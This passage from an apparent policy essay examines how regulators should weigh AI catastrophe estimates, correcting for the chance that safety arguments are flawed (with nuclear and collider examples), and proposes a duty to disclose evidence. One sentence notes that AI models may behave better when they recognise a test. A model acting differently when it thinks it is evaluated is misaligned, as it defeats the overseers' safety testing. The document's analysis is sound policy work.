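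Unlike extinction, a mistaken pause still leaves people alive to repeal it. This is a good reason to regard an ordinary pause as more reversible than a launch that might kill everyone. It is a weaker reason to prefer a halt whose enforcers could prevent its repeal, and a later repeal does not help the people who die before it.

Sunstein also describes a second kind of irreversibility, in which a loss differs in kind from anything people could receive in return. Someone who mourns an extinct species of tiger does not think of the loss as a sum of money. Many people would say the same of human extinction, or of a parent who died waiting for a treatment. If they are right, putting C and L on a single scale leaves something out. But as Sunstein acknowledges, this idea does not support any particular policy, and both sides in the AI debate can appeal to it.

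### How far to trust a very low estimate

All these calculations need a probability of disaster, and a developer might offer a very low one. Ord and colleagues explain why officials should not take such a figure at face value. A report that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance on the assumption that its argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

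P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A).

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The second term is then one in a million, so the overall risk is about a thousand times higher than the report's figure. A flaw rate of one in a thousand may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite one statistical estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if all journals received the scrutiny that leading ones do.

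The flaw could be in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics, but their model left out reactions involving one form of lithium. They predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

A safety report for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York also had a gap. Some people feared that the collider might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, partly because cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the visible planets and stars. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the argument estimated.

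The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be around to observe it if the Earth had not survived. They corrected for this and found an even lower risk, so the collider still appeared safe, but officials had been relying on a flawed argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) raises the same problem for judges. A physicist had put the chance that a later collider at CERN would cause a black-hole disaster at below 10⁻⁴⁰, but the chance that such an estimate is wrong is vastly greater than that.

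The problem would be worse for AI. Suppose a developer submits a safety case that puts the risk of losing control at one in 100,000, the limit *Affirmative safety* suggests. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of disaster if it is, the real risk is about 11 times the limit. A second, independent and equally reliable argument would bring the risk back close to the limit, because the extra risk arises only if both are flawed.

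Physicists did something like this for the CERN collider. They argued that any black holes it produced would evaporate, that stable ones would be harmless for a different reason, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. AI developers will find it harder to produce independent arguments. For example, tests of a model's behaviour and comparisons with earlier models could both fail if models behave better when they recognise a test.

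### Forecasts of doom, stagnation and tyranny

Very high estimates are just as vulnerable to errors in the arguments behind them. Suppose somebody argues that superintelligence is 99% likely to kill everyone. If there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is 10% if it is, the overall risk is about 81%. A planner with a threshold of 1% still favours restraint. But in Bostrom's surgery model with no safety progress, the threshold is 97%, and the same correction changes the answer from never launching to launching now. So the correction helps planners when the threshold is low and decentralists when it is high.

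Moderate estimates usually change less, but the change can still matter. With the same allowance for a flaw, a 1.5% chance of catastrophe, the middle of Belrose's range, becomes about 3.2%. If L is 99 times C and a plan would remove half the danger, the threshold is about 2%, so the allowance raises the estimate above the threshold and favors the plan. Her estimate for tyranny, about 35%, changes proportionally less, falling to 29% if the chance of tyranny is 5% when her argument is flawed.

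Planners make reassuring estimates too. A campaigner might argue that a pause has only a 0.1% chance of becoming permanent. If there is a 10% chance that this argument is wrong, and a 30% chance of permanence in that case, the overall chance of permanence is about 3%. That hardly matters when the limit is 42%, but it would matter a great deal in the version of the surgery model with a starting risk of 20%, where even a 0.1% chance of permanence cancelled the benefit of waiting. The same allowance for error should apply to predictions of endless stagnation.

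As Ord and colleagues acknowledge, the method has a serious weakness because hardly anyone knows what probability to give a catastrophe if the argument against it fails. With a 10% chance of a flaw, a critic who puts that probability at 0.1% adds 0.01 percentage points to the risk, and one who puts it at 50% adds five. Critics can reach almost any conclusion if they are free to choose the number. The method therefore gives good reason to distrust a claim that the risk is one in a billion, but it is poorly suited to calculating the true risk.

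Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations independently, and that researchers check whether a method correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents. They also recommend that one team try to estimate the risk objectively while a second tries to demonstrate it, with each repeatedly criticising the other's work. Governments could require these checks for forecasts about tyranny and stagnation as well as for safety cases.

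### A duty for whoever holds the evidence

Whoever already has the evidence can usually produce it most easily. Judge Weeramantry made a similar point about France's nuclear tests. Casper and colleagues want process rules to bring out such evidence about AI, and they find that Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, Britain and the United States could all do much more.

In the launch example, if the developer already had a perfect test result and such a duty made it hand the result over at once, the expected value would rise from 4.5 to 9.5, a gain equal to half the benefit of a safe launch. Even a result that missed half of real dangers would add 2.5. Disclosure is worthwhile whenever it loses less value than it adds, and handing over an existing file usually loses much less than a year's delay.

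A duty to produce the evidence one holds would apply to both sides. Developers have test results, incident records and information about how they use their models internally. Governments know more about whether inspectors could find a hidden data centre, what foreign laboratories are doing and how officials would use emergency powers. A government that proposed a halt would have to produce what it knows about enforcement, including anything that suggests the halt would fail or become permanent. This seems fairer than making developers prove everything, since a company has no special knowledge of whether a treaty would lead to tyranny.

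One objection is that companies would avoid learning anything they might have to disclose. The duty should therefore include running reasonable tests as well as handing over results. If a company refused, officials could assume that the missing results were unfavourable, as courts sometimes do when a party destroys or withholds documents. They should make this assumption only when the company could have run the test at a reasonable cost. Otherwise, companies could be faulted for not running tests that nobody knows how to run, which would again demand proof they can't provide.

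A company could also report only its most flattering results, or give officials more documents than they can review. Outside evaluators with access to the model would reduce this problem. Governments have good reasons to keep some intelligence secret, but they would be tempted to withhold more than they need to.

The larger difficulty is that some of the most important evidence does not exist, such as a reliable test of whether the first superintelligence will obey its developers. A company that has run every useful test and disclosed the results has done its duty, even if the results are inconclusive. Officials would still need a default, and they should base it on how bad and how lasting each mistake would be, because knowing that the company has inconclusive results would do little to help them judge either.
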